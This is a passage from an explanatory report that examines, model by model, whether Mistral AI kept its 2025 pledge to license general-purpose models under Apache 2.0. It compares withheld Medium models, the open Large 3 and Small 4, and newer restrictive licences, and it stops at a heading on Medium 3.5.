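# Whether Mistral AI kept its 2025 pledge to license its general-purpose models under Apache 2.0

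## What Mistral promised in January 2025

Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, released Mistral Small 3 on 30 January 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In the last paragraph of the announcement, *Mistral Small 3* (2025), the company said it was renewing its commitment to using Apache 2.0 for its "general purpose models". It added that it would gradually move away from the Mistral Research License (MRL), which it wrote in 2024 and which lets people download a model for research but not use it in business.

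### Weights and licences

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Mistral Small 3 has 24 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, retrain it for a particular purpose, and keep using it after the developer discontinues it. According to Mistral AI, a compressed copy of Small 3 runs on a single high-end gaming graphics card.

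A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, regardless of what the licence allows. It is API-only if the developer doesn't publish the weights and the public can use the model only through a hosted service. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another.) Paying customers, such as a bank or a ministry, can sometimes negotiate a private installation of an API-only model, but the term describes only public access.

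Apache 2.0 lets anyone who has a model's weights use them, commercially or not, and change, share or sell them. Anyone who redistributes them must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Mistral cannot withdraw the licence from a model it has already released, but it can choose a different one for the next model, so a promise about future models mattered to the people who build on them.

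Mistral's website describes Apache 2.0 inconsistently. In a 2026 FAQ, Mistral AI described its open-weight models as Apache 2.0 "for research/individual use" and told companies that commercial deployment needs a separate Mistral licence. Apache 2.0 contains no such limit. *Model weights*, a page of Mistral AI's developer documentation, correctly describes the licence as permitting use "without any constraints". Where a FAQ and the licence on the model disagree, the licence is the better guide.

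### Mistral's licences before 2025

Mistral AI released its first model under Apache 2.0 in September 2023, and Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) said users could use it "without restrictions". The company released a larger model under the same licence that December, announced in Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), and a still larger one, Mixtral 8x22B, in April 2024. Mistral AI's *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024), which announced Mixtral 8x22B, discusses the licence under the heading "Truly open".

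Mistral had never promised to give all its models away, though. On the day it released Mistral 7B, it published a statement of its aims, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), in which it committed to releasing "the strongest open models in parallel to developing our commercial offering". The commercial offering was to include proprietary models that customers could install on their own servers, with access to the weights and source code.

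The commercial models soon became the stronger ones. On 26 February 2024 Mistral launched its new flagship, Mistral Large. According to Simon Willison's *Mistral Large* (2024), the public could use it only through the API, as with Mistral Medium two months earlier. According to Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024), the model was available on the company's own platform and on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and customers with sensitive uses could install it privately. Microsoft also took a small stake in Mistral as part of the Azure partnership.

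Sifted's *Mistral’s deal with Microsoft is causing controversy* (2024), published two days after the launch, quoted complaints from an open-source forum ("GREED", wrote one user) and from Andreas Goeldi, a partner at the venture capital firm b2venture, who doubted that Mistral would now fully live up to its early ideals of openness. Goeldi also thought that Mistral had to charge for its work somehow, and Sifted noted that the company had always said it would sell commercial models alongside the open ones. On 7 March the economist Rémi Bourgeot (2024), in *Mistral AI in Microsoft’s Orbit*, wrote of a "proprietary U-turn", though he blamed much of it on Europe's shortage of funding and markets.

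In May 2024 Mistral published the weights of Codestral, a model for writing code, but restricted their use under a new Mistral AI Non-Production License. Mistral AI (2024) said the same day that other firms were building "high-margin products with our models", sometimes without contributing to Mistral's own success, research or independence. The licence was meant to ensure that those who built a business on Mistral's work did so on fair terms. Mistral would divide its products into two families, one under the new licence and the other still under Apache 2.0.

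The next day, Willison (2024) called the terms "extremely restrictive" in *Codestral*. He quoted a clause that limited users to testing, research, personal use and evaluation outside production, and barred them from supplying the model in the course of business even free of charge. But he credited Mistral with describing the model as "open-weights" and not as "open source". On 31 May, BigDATAwire (2024) called the word "open" debatable for a model whose licence ruled out "any internal usage by employees in the context of the company's business activities". It also reported that Mistral had given no reasons for the restrictions, and guessed that they were due to copyrighted training data. Mistral had published its commercial reasons for them two days earlier.

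### What the research licence forbids

Mistral released its next flagship, Mistral Large 2, in July 2024 under a different restrictive licence, the Mistral Research License (MRL). The model had 123 billion parameters and, unlike the first Mistral Large, its weights could be downloaded. Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, judged it "not as open as Llama 3.1", which Meta had released a day earlier.

The central restriction in Mistral AI's licence is clause 3.2, which lets users employ the model only for "Research Purposes". The research must be personal, scientific or academic, non-profit, and "not directly or indirectly connected to any commercial activities or business operations". Mistral lists some uses that do not qualify. Company staff and contractors may not use the model in their daily tasks. Nobody working for a company may use it in an activity intended to generate revenue, including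 tests and proofs of concept. A commercial entity may not distribute the model, even for free, and hosting it as an online service counts as distribution.

These limits also cover modified versions of the model and its outputs. Mistral claims no ownership of the outputs, but a program written with Large 2 under this licence cannot be used commercially. If a user breaks the terms, Mistral may end the licence, and the user must then delete every copy. Anyone who wants wider rights must ask for a separate licence, which Mistral may grant or refuse at its sole discretion. On the plain wording, an engineer would therefore have needed Mistral's permission even to test whether Large 2 was good enough for a paid product.

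By the end of 2024 the MRL covered much of the range. Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists Mistral Large, the small Ministral 8B and the image-reading Pixtral Large under it. IBM's *What is Mistral AI?*, an overview of the models on offer in the autumn of 2024, adds that September's version of Mistral Small had the same licence. It also reports that Mistral's own "general purpose" class held Large 2, Small and the 12-billion-parameter NeMo. Of these, only NeMo, the smallest, was under Apache 2.0.

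### The pledge, clause by clause

In the January announcement, Mistral gave no reason for changing course. Criticism of its licences was by then between six months and a year old, but the timing does not show that the criticism caused the change. Mistral twice mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose openly released reasoning model R1 was then new. It called R1 "a great and complementary piece of open-source technology" and presented Small 3 as a base on which others could build reasoning models. Competition from free models is a plausible motive for the change.

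The opening clause commits Mistral to Apache 2.0 for "our general purpose models", a term the company did not define. The classification that IBM described is the closest to a definition from the time, but it put the Apache-licensed Mixtral models in a separate "research" class even though they also handled general text. Mistral's later catalogues are clearer. A 2026 version of Mistral AI's *Models* describes "generalist" models as "suitable for a broad range of tasks" and "specialist" models as tuned for a domain or a given purpose. It lists Mistral Medium 3.1 and the reasoning model Magistral Medium as generalist, and Codestral and the software engineering model Devstral 2 as specialist.

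Mistral has since come to treat coding as part of what a general-purpose model does. Mistral AI's *Models Overview*, a later version of the catalogue, lists Medium 3.5 as generalist and describes it as optimised for coding and for agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks in many steps. Mistral AI's *Research* page includes coding among the uses that general-purpose models are built for. These labels postdate the pledge, so they cannot prove what Mistral meant in January 2025. But they are the company's own, and it would be hard for Mistral to argue that a model it sells as a generalist falls outside a promise about general-purpose models.

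Mistral also said it would move away from the MRL "progressively", but it set no deadline and did not offer to relicense models it had already released. The list in Mistral AI's *Model weights*, which includes Magistral Small from June 2025, still has three models under the MRL. Mistral retired the original Large 2 from its service on 30 March 2025, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* page still shows the old licence. The clause names only the MRL, so Mistral could honour it while withholding a model's weights or writing a new restrictive licence under another name.

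The next sentence closes most of this gap. "As with Mistral Small 3", Mistral wrote, the weights would be available to download and run locally, and users would be free to modify them and use them "in any capacity". A model does not fit this description if its weights are not public or if its licence excludes a class of company or a line of business. Mistral said it would also offer "these models" through its own API and its cloud partners, so hosted access would be in addition to the downloadable weights.

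In the last sentence, Mistral made an exception by offering "additional commercial models" to customers who need "specialized capabilities". Its examples were more speed and context (the amount of text a model can take in at once), knowledge of a particular domain, and models for single tasks such as code completion. Domain knowledge and code completion are specialised in the ordinary sense, but speed and context are not, because a general-purpose model that runs faster or reads longer documents is still general-purpose. A generous reading of those two examples would let Mistral sell many of its general models as commercial products. However, the examples don't include greater overall ability, which had set Mistral Large apart from the free models in 2024.

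### Two ways to read it

On a strict reading, Mistral promised to release every later general-purpose model under Apache 2.0. The wording supports this reading, since Mistral wrote "our general purpose models" without "some" or "most" and described in the future tense what users would be able to do with them. The exception for specialised models also supports it, because Mistral had little need to reserve those models for sale if it remained free to sell any general model. The state of the range in late 2024 is further support. NeMo already had Apache 2.0 and Small 3 had just received it, so the flagship, Large, was the obvious general-purpose model left for the promise to change.

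On a loose reading, Mistral promised to keep releasing some general-purpose models under Apache 2.0 while it sold others. The best evidence for this reading is the word "renewing", since a company can renew only a commitment it has already made. Mistral had promised open models "in parallel" with commercial ones in 2023, and two product families under two licences in May 2024. Neither promise was to release every general-purpose model under Apache 2.0. In the last sentence, Mistral describes its commercial models as "complementing what we contribute to the community", which fits a company that decides release by release what to contribute, and the word "progressively" gives it further leeway.

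Readers at the time leaned towards the strict version, with some caution. On the day of the release, Willison (2025) wrote in *Mistral Small 3* that Mistral was moving away from the research licence "at least for their core models". The Decoder's *New Mistral Small 3 does more with less under Apache license* reported that Mistral was switching to a licence that allows commercial use and would continue to offer specialised commercial models. Its summary applied the switch to Mistral's "general language models" as a group.

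The strict reading is much easier to break than the loose one, because a single general-purpose model without an Apache 2.0 license is enough, perhaps allowing for a short transition. Mistral released Medium 3 as a proprietary model in May 2025. Willison (2025) observed in *Medium is the new large* that customers could host it themselves but the public could not download it. The loose reading fails only if Mistral stops releasing general-purpose models under Apache 2.0, or releases only ones that few people would choose. Mistral went well beyond what the loose reading required when it released its flagship Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025 (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025).

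## Medium 3, Magistral and Devstral: the models withheld in 2025

Mistral AI released Mistral Medium 3 on 7 May 2025, 97 days after the pledge, and did not publish its weights. The model accepts text and images. In launch material that NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* repeats, Mistral described it as "frontier-class, particularly in categories of professional use" and said it stood out in coding and technical subjects. According to Willison, Mistral charged $0.40 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $2 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, and Mistral claimed that Medium 3 had similar benchmark scores.

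Customers could also run Medium 3 on their own machines if they had at least four GPUs. The Decoder reported that companies could train the model further and tune it for their industry. Willison, who called the model closed source, found this offer more interesting than the price. He also noticed a hint at the bottom of the launch post, where Mistral said it was working on something "large" over the next few weeks and was "excited to 'open' up what's to come". Mistral released its next flagship, Large 3, under Apache 2.0, but not until December.

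### Why private installation is not enough

A private installation offers a bank that wants to keep its data in-house many of the same benefits as open weights. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued for this approach at the ATxSummit conference in Singapore in 2025. Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI* quotes him as saying that customers and partners have access to the software "so that even if we disappear, they still can maintain it".

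But a customer has to reach an agreement with Mistral first, and Mistral decides whom it deals with and on what terms. In the pledge, Mistral offered installations on customers' premises or in their private clouds in addition to the public download.

The difference also matters to people who are not customers. In its 2023 statement of aims, Mistral AI argued that open models would let public institutions and private companies audit AI systems for flaws. Outside researchers could query Medium 3 through the API but could not inspect or alter the model itself.

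### Medium 3 and the exception for specialised models

Medium 3 is a poor fit for all of the pledge's examples of specialised capabilities: speed, context, domain knowledge and single tasks. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3* gives its context as 128,000 tokens, the same as Small 3.1, which Mistral had released openly in March. Speed was the selling point of the Small models, and Mensch said in Singapore that "the larger the model, the more latency you will have". Professional use covers too many fields to count as one domain. Microsoft's *mistral-medium-2505*, the Azure catalogue entry, lists the model's "reasoning, knowledge, coding and vision capabilities", which is a fair description of a general-purpose model. Mistral's catalogue later classed the updated version, Medium 3.1, as generalist.

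Medium 3's advantage over the free models was mostly greater ability. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* gives it 133 on a score that combines many benchmarks, compared with 126 for Mistral's open-weight flagship of July 2024 and 132 for each of two open-weight models that Meta and Alibaba released in April 2025. By that measure, the model Mistral withheld was well ahead of its own earlier work but barely ahead of what anyone could download from its competitors.

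The best defence of Mistral is that it had said it would sell commercial models to enterprises, and Medium 3 was one. Its product page advertised "Simplified enterprise deployments", and on the same day Mistral launched Le Chat Enterprise, a corporate assistant built on the model. A customer who found Small too weak might also say that extra ability was the kind of special need for which the pledge allowed commercial models.

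However, the exception depends on what a model can do, not on who buys it. Businesses used the open models too. When Mistral announced Small 3, it said that banks were evaluating it for fraud detection and healthcare providers for sorting patients, yet it treated Small 3 as the example of what the pledge covered. If selling a model to enterprises made it specialised, Mistral could exempt any model by choosing its customers. Treating extra ability as a speciality would likewise exempt every flagship. Medium 3 therefore broke the pledge on the strict reading, but not on the loose one, since Mistral was still releasing Small models under Apache 2.0.

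Mistral does not appear to have published the weights later. Mistral AI's list of downloadable models from October 2025 includes neither Medium 3 nor Medium 3.1, which came out on 12 August. Mistral AI's *Changelog*, which runs to October 2026, records no release of weights for either. Epoch AI still listed Medium 3 as closed in May 2026. That month Mistral deprecated both versions and told developers to use Medium 3.5, according to its page for Medium 3 and Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1* (2025). Developers who relied on the API could keep using Medium 3 only as long as Mistral kept it running, whereas with the weights they could have ignored the notice.

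### Magistral

On 10 June 2025 Mistral released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It published the weights of the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small under Apache 2.0. It offered Magistral Medium through its chatbot, its API and Amazon's cloud, and told companies that wanted a private installation to contact its sales team. Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025) called Medium "a more powerful, enterprise version", and Willison's *Magistral* described it as "API-only".

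According to the technical paper, *Magistral* (2025), Mistral made Magistral Medium by training Medium 3 further with reinforcement learning. The model attempted mathematics and coding problems, a program checked its answers, and training strengthened whatever led to correct ones. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose by nearly 50% over Medium 3. Mistral then used material generated by Magistral Medium to help train Magistral Small, which it built on Small 3.

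Magistral Small therefore gave the public some of the closed model's ability. It scored 70.7% on the same competition, against 73.6% for Medium. The gap was wider when each model made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, with Small scoring 83.3% and Medium 90%. The paper also explains the training method in detail, including the rewards and problem filtering, so other developers could try it on their own models.

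Mistral updated both models on 24 July and again on 17 September, without changing how it licensed either one. Open Source For You's *French Startup Mistral AI Expands Open Source With Magistral Small 1.2 Release* (2025) confirms that the September version of Small had the Apache licence. Mistral's October list of weights doesn't include any version of Magistral Medium.

Whether Magistral Medium falls under the exception is harder to decide than for Medium 3. In its announcement, Mistral promoted the model's "domain-specific" reasoning and said that it offered a traceable thought process "unlike general-purpose models". VentureBeat reported that it cost $2 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, respectively five times and two and a half times the price of Medium 3. Customers with simple questions had little reason to pay that much, and in this sense the model served a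 special need.

But in the same announcement, Mistral called Magistral "ideal for general purpose use" where a task needs longer thought, and recommended it for legal research, financial forecasting, software development and storytelling. These uses span too many fields for the model to count as specialised in one domain, and training on mathematics and code did not make it narrow either. The paper reports that the model kept most of its earlier abilities, and that its understanding of images held steady or improved even though the training used only text.

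The January announcement is also evidence against the exception. Just before the pledge, Mistral told readers to expect "small and large Mistral models with boosted reasoning capabilities in the coming weeks". So it was already planning reasoning models of more than one size when it wrote the list of specialised capabilities, and it left reasoning off the list. Mistral later classed Magistral Medium as generalist in its catalogue, and The Decoder reported that by April 2026 Medium 3.5 had replaced both Magistral and Medium 3.1 in Mistral's chatbot. Withholding Magistral Medium probably broke the pledge on the strict reading, though Mistral has a better argument here than for Medium 3.

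### Devstral and Codestral

Mistral developed Devstral, a family of models for software engineering, with the company All Hands AI. It released Devstral Small under Apache 2.0 on 21 May 2025, and The Decoder reported at the time that a larger version would follow within weeks. Devstral Medium came out on 10 July with an update of Small. According to The Decoder's *Mistral says its latest coding model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Medium was available through the API and scored 61.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The updated Small scored 53.6%.

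The exception plausibly applies here. A model that edits several files and runs tools does more than complete code, but it is still specialised for software development. Mistral also deliberately narrowed the model. According to Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 1.0*, the company started from the general-purpose Small 3.1 and removed the part that processes images before training it for coding. The page also repeats the exception almost word for word, stating that for enterprises with specialised needs, Mistral "will release commercial models beyond what Mistral AI contributes to the community".

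Keeping Devstral Medium closed did not break Mistral's pledge, though it may have disappointed people who found Devstral Small too weak for their work. Mistral gave away Devstral Small, a coding model it could have sold, though the pledge did not require that either.

Codestral, Mistral's model for code completion, is the clearest case because code completion is the example used in the pledge. Mistral released a new version on 30 July 2025, but its October list of weights includes only the original from May 2024, under the old non-production licence. Withholding the new version was consistent with even the strictest reading of the pledge.

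### Opening the small models and selling the large ones

By the autumn of 2025, Mistral had withheld models in the Medium 3, Magistral and Devstral families. The dates below come from its changelog, and the licences from its list of weights.

| Family | Weights under Apache 2.0 | Weights withheld | Does the exception cover the withheld model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Small 3.1 (March), Small 3.2 (June) | Medium 3 (May), Medium 3.1 (August) | No |
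| Reasoning | Magistral Small (June, July, September) | Magistral Medium (June, July, September) | Probably not |
| Software engineering | Devstral Small (May, July) | Devstral Medium (July) | Plausibly |
| Code completion | None | Codestral 2508 (July) | Yes |

Size is a better predictor than specialisation of which models Mistral withheld. In each pair, Mistral opened the smaller model and sold the larger one, whatever the model was for. If it had been following the exception for specialised models, it would have opened Medium 3 and could have withheld Devstral Small.

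On the day Magistral launched, VentureBeat reported that Mistral had faced criticism over Medium 3, and that some in the open-source community worried the company was drifting towards a closed approach like OpenAI's. VentureBeat named no critics, so it is hard to tell how widespread the complaint was. It described Magistral Small as a return to Mistral's roots, but also said the dual release let the company "have its cake and eat it too".

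In early 2024, before the pledge, Mensch told the investor Elad Gil in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI* that Mistral took an "open core approach", with a platform built on its open models and commercial models added to it. In software, open core usually means giving away a basic product and charging for a fuller one, which closely matches Mistral's 2025 releases.

Mensch's public remarks in 2025 put more weight on openness. On 20 March, seven weeks before Medium 3, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying of Mistral's approach, "It's as open as you can be". He said the company shared its weights and many of its findings, but kept some trade secrets because they were valuable in its work with customers. In Singapore he acknowledged a trade-off between openness and making money, but said Mistral was committed to open source "and will remain so". Computer Weekly's account of the talk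 gives no reason for withholding Medium 3 in particular.

Mistral most likely withheld the models for commercial reasons. Mensch said most of its business came from helping companies deploy AI. If the weights of its best model were free, another consultancy could install it for the same clients, and a cloud company could rent it out, without paying Mistral. In 2024, Mistral had complained about firms that built profitable products on its models and gave little back. It also had growing sales to protect. Axios' *Mistral debuts its first reasoning models* (2025) cited a source who put its contracted sales at over $100 million, 15 months after its first paid products.

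Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm a16z, who sits on Mistral's board, saw openness as good for business, however. He told Axios on 10 June that open source was Mistral's key selling point, more than its being European. He expected companies to move from proprietary AI to open models because they "want cheaper, faster and more control". That day, Mistral's two most capable new models, Medium 3 and Magistral Medium, were closed.

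## The models released under Apache 2.0, from Small 3.1 to Large 3 and Small 4

Mistral withheld its Medium models in 2025 but kept releasing Small models under Apache 2.0. In December it gave its new flagship, Large 3, the same licence, which no earlier Large model had received.

### Small 3.1 and Small 3.2

Mistral released Small 3.1 on 17 March 2025, less than seven weeks after the pledge. *Mistral Small 3.1* (2025) calls it "a versatile model designed to handle a wide range of generative AI tasks". It has 24 billion parameters, like Small 3, but it also reads images and has a context of 128,000 tokens. *Mistral Models*, a table of the company's open models from June 2025, lists Small 3's context as 32,000 tokens. Mistral thus quadrupled the context of a free model, although the pledge had named context as something it might reserve for commercial customers.

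Mistral published both a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to answer requests. Developers often start from the base model when they want to build something of their own. Mistral said it was releasing both because outside developers had already made good reasoning models from Small 3, such as DeepHermes 24B by Nous Research.

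Small 3.2 followed in June 2025. Mistral AI's own page for the model, *Mistral Small 3.2*, gives its license as Apache 2.0, though Wikipedia's table of Mistral models wrongly calls it proprietary. Mistral AI's October 2025 list of weights has a download link for the model but no base version, though developers could still use the base version from March. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral just updated its open source Small model from 3.1 to 3.2*, the update made the model better at following precise instructions and less likely to repeat itself endlessly, without changing the overall architecture.

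Both releases fit the pledge, whether it is read strictly or loosely. They show that Mistral kept the pledge for its small general-purpose models, which cost the company the least to give away.

### Ministral 3 and Large 3

On 2 December 2025 Mistral released models of four sizes, all under Apache 2.0. The three smaller ones, called Ministral 3, have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each comes in a base, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning version, and all nine models can read images. Mistral reported that the 14-billion-parameter reasoning version scored 85% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The company's catalogue lists the Ministral models as generalist, so the pledge covers them. The previous Ministral 8B, from October 2024, was under the research licence, and the 3-billion-parameter model from the same month does not appear in the list of downloadable weights.

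The fourth model was Mistral Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters. Its network contains many separate parts, called experts, and only a few of them work on any one token, so about 41 billion parameters are active at a time. This makes the model much faster and cheaper to run than its size suggests, though the machine still has to hold all 675 billion parameters in memory. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips and called it "our most capable model to date".

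Large 3 is the strongest single piece of evidence that Mistral meant the pledge. The company could have satisfied the loose reading with Small and Ministral alone, but it also released the model it had most reason to sell under Apache 2.0. It had offered earlier Large models first only through an API and then under a research licence. The model card for the last version of Large 2, from November 2024, still gives the licence as ["mrl"]. Companies can put Large 3, released thirteen months later, into paid products without asking Mistral's permission.

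Large 3 is also clearly the kind of model the pledge was about. On the launch page, Mistral described it as an "open-weight, general-purpose, flagship" model. The company also called it general-purpose in its model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, and recommended it for everyday assistants, long documents, office work and coding.

The card gives the licence as Apache 2.0, for commercial and non-commercial use. Below that, Mistral tells users not to infringe third parties' rights, including intellectual property rights. This instruction doesn't conflict with the promise of use "in any capacity", because infringement is already unlawful and the instruction doesn't exclude any type of company or line of business. A purist could still object to any addition, since Apache 2.0 has no such sentence.

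Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, although some accounts wrongly say that its Large models stayed closed after the pledge. It had released no new Large model since November 2024, so for ten months after the pledge businesses could not freely use its newest flagship. An observer in the autumn of 2025 could reasonably have expected this to continue. Large 4, which Mistral released in 2026 under a more restrictive licence, also has downloadable weights.

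With Large 3, Mistral also broke its pattern from the previous summer of opening small models and selling larger ones. Medium 3.1 was still closed in December, so the public could download Mistral's best model but not its mid-sized one. Mistral did not explain the difference. It said Large 3 was level with the best open-weight models, so customers could have downloaded one of those if Mistral had withheld Large 3. But this was nearly as true of Medium 3, which Mistral kept closed in May. The launch post does advertise a service in which Mistral trains models on a customer's own data, and a company that earns its money this way loses less by publishing weights.

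Few people can run Large 3 themselves. Even in its most compressed official format, it needs a server with eight A100 or H100 chips, while Small 3.1 runs on one gaming card or a Mac with 32 GB of memory. For most users, the licence matters because it lets any company host the model without a separate agreement. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and several others offered Mistral 3 models on launch day. Mistral itself charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens for Large 3, close to its prices for the closed Medium 3.

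### The missing reasoning version of Large 3

Mistral published Large 3 in base and instruction-tuned versions and added, "A reasoning version is coming soon!" It does not appear to have released one under any licence. *Mistral Large 3.0*, a page about the model family that the company keeps for regulatory purposes, still listed only the two original versions in June 2026. The company's full catalogue in November 2026 has a single entry for Large 3, among the deprecated models.

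The Large line gained reasoning in October 2026, with a different model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* describes a hybrid that can answer directly or reason first, licensed under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. Mistral has therefore never released a reasoning model of its largest size under Apache 2.0.

This did not break the pledge, which covers only models that Mistral releases, but it made the release less valuable. When Large 3 came out, it ranked second among open models without reasoning on LMArena, a site where people vote on competing answers, but sixth among all open models, because four reasoning models ranked above it. Mistral conceded in the model card that dedicated reasoning models could do better on strict reasoning tasks. The licence lets other developers train a reasoning version from the published base model and sell it, but few can afford to train a model of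 this size.

Mistral deprecated its hosted version of Large 3 on 31 October 2026 and told developers to use Large 4 for new work, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025). Unlike users of Medium 3, developers who built on Large 3 can keep using it under its original licence, on their own servers or with another host.

### Small 4

Mistral released Small 4 under Apache 2.0 on 16 March 2026, "continuing our commitment to open, accessible, and customizable AI" (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026). The model has 119 billion parameters, with about 6 billion active for each token. Mistral said buyers could use it unmodified "for general-purpose use". Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, calls it "a powerful general-purpose model for any task".

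Small 4 combines the ordinary Small models with Magistral for reasoning, Pixtral for images and Devstral for software engineering, which had been separate product lines. Developers can set how much the model reasons on each request. At "none" it replies in the style of Small 3.2, and at "high" it reasons at the length of the earlier Magistral models. Mistral reported that Small 4 with reasoning on matched or beat GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on tests of long documents, coding and mathematics, and wrote much shorter answers.

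The merger affects how much the pledge's exception for specialised models matters. In 2025 Mistral sold Magistral Medium and Devstral Medium as separate products, and the pledge allowed it to keep any dedicated coding model for paying customers. With Small 4, it combined reasoning, image reading and agentic coding in one general-purpose model and released it under Apache 2.0. Magistral Small and Devstral Small already had that licence, so the functions were not new to Mistral's free models, but users no longer had to choose between them. Mistral also said that Small 4 could handle three times as many requests per second as Small 3, and it doubled the context of Small 3.1 to 256,000 tokens. Speed and context were the two most doubtful items on the pledge's list of specialised capabilities, and Mistral did not use either as a reason to withhold this model.

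Small 4, however, has about five times as many parameters as Small 3, and Mistral recommends data-centre hardware as the minimum for running it. People who had run Small 3 on a gaming computer could use the Ministral models or stay with Small 3.2, which Mistral deprecated on its own service in April 2026.

### What became of the research licence

Mistral also promised to move away from the MRL, and it did so immediately for new models. In its June 2025 table of open models, every MRL entry dates from 2024, and all five entries from 2025 are under Apache 2.0. The October 2025 list adds no newer MRL model. In October 2026, Mistral's page of current models labelled Large 3 and Small 4 as Apache 2.0 and listed no model under the MRL.

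Mistral did not extend the change to its 2024 models, and Mistral Large, Pixtral Large and Ministral 8B kept their old licence. The October 2025 list puts "Mistral Small" under Apache 2.0 without giving a version. Because the list includes a download of the September 2024 model, a reader could conclude that Mistral had relicensed it. However, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 2.0* (2024), the model's own page, still described it in November 2026 as having "open weights under an MRL license".

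Mistral replaced these models instead of freeing them:

| Model from 2024 under the MRL | Later model under Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small (September) | Small 3 (January 2025) |
| Ministral 8B (October) | Ministral 3 8B (December 2025) |
| Mistral Large 2 (July, updated in November) | Large 3 (December 2025) |
| Pixtral Large (November) | Large 3, which also reads images |

The replacements are probably enough for someone starting a project, but they are less useful to a laboratory that spent 2024 adapting Large 2. If it wants to sell the result, it must get a licence from Mistral or repeat the work on a newer model. The pledge did not offer to relicense old models, so Mistral kept this part of the pledge in full.

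Mistral still used a non-commercial licence after the MRL ended. The October 2026 page lists Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model, under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use. This does not breach the promise about general-purpose models, because speech generation is a specialised task.

### The objection about training data

On the day Mistral released Large 3, Andreas Liesenfeld (2025) used the website of the European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded project that rates how open AI models are, to accuse the company of "open-washing". Liesenfeld objected that Mistral called the model open source when it had published the weights but kept the training data secret, and argued that this draws attention away from projects that disclose much more, such as the Swiss model Apertus. Liesenfeld also found it jarring that Mistral had recently signed an Open Source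 Initiative letter supporting open data.

The facts behind the charge are undisputed. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) records an Apache 2.0 license and downloadable weights for both versions, but no training code and no information on the data. Mistral AI says in its help pages that it does not disclose its datasets, to protect its intellectual property and the quality of its models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which assessed Medium 3, gave the company zero on all 20 questions about training data, including those on its size and languages.

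Mistral has since disclosed a little about its training data. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form that EU law requires, covers the three versions of Ministral 3 8B and lists Small 3.1 as the model they depend on. A summary of this kind gives much less information than the datasets themselves would.

Liesenfeld has a good case against Mistral's use of the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative's definition for AI, as Stanford CRFM applies it, calls for a list of the public training data and where to get it, which Mistral doesn't provide. Yet Mistral called Small 4 "fully open source", when "open-weight" would have been accurate. But Liesenfeld overstates the practical damage by writing that true performance evaluation is impossible without the data. Anyone with the weights can test Large 3 on new problems, although they can't rule out that its training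 data included the answers to older, published ones.

None of this breaks the pledge, in which Mistral said nothing about data. Apache 2.0 does not require developers to publish data either. Mistral had released models under Apache 2.0 since 2023 while keeping its datasets private, so readers of the pledge had no reason to expect Mistral to publish them.

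## Devstral 2, Medium 3.5 and Large 4: open weights with restrictions

On 9 December 2025, a week after it released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, Mistral published the weights of a coding model, Devstral 2, under a new licence that excludes big companies. In April 2026 it published the weights of Medium 3.5 under a licence with the same name as Devstral 2's. It published those of Large 4 in October under another new licence, aimed at restricting companies that host models for others.

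### Devstral 2 and the revenue limit

Devstral 2 has 123 billion parameters and is built for software engineering. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) is based on the MIT License, which, like Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and sell the work. Mistral kept most of the wording but added that nobody may "exercise any rights under this license" if their company's worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. The Stack reported the change in *Mistral's latest open-weights coding model has a new license with revenue limits*.

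The limit equals $240 million a year, which most start-ups don't reach. It applies to "global consolidated" revenue, so even a ten-person subsidiary of a large group would exceed it. Because the test uses the previous month's revenue, a retailer with high December sales could lose its rights in January and regain them in February.

The condition also counts the revenue of "your employer". Read literally, this bars an engineer at a large bank from running Devstral 2 at home for a hobby project. It apparently also bars a researcher at a university that takes in more than $20 million a month, since a university is an employer even if it is not a company. The old research licence (MRL), which Mistral had promised to move away from, allowed academic research at institutions of any size, so the new licence is stricter for these researchers.

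The limit also covers "derivatives, modifications, or combined works", whoever supplies them. If a start-up retrains Devstral 2 on its own code and publishes the result, a company over the limit may not use that version either, and the start-up cannot waive the rule. Such a company can use Mistral's hosted service or ask for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse at its sole discretion.

Mistral released a smaller version, Devstral Small 2, under Apache 2.0, as it had the first Devstral Small. Most companies could download and use the larger model, Devstral 2, which made it more open than its predecessor, Devstral Medium. The restrictions on Devstral 2 did not break the pledge, which allowed other terms for specialised models, such as those for code.

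### Medium 3.5

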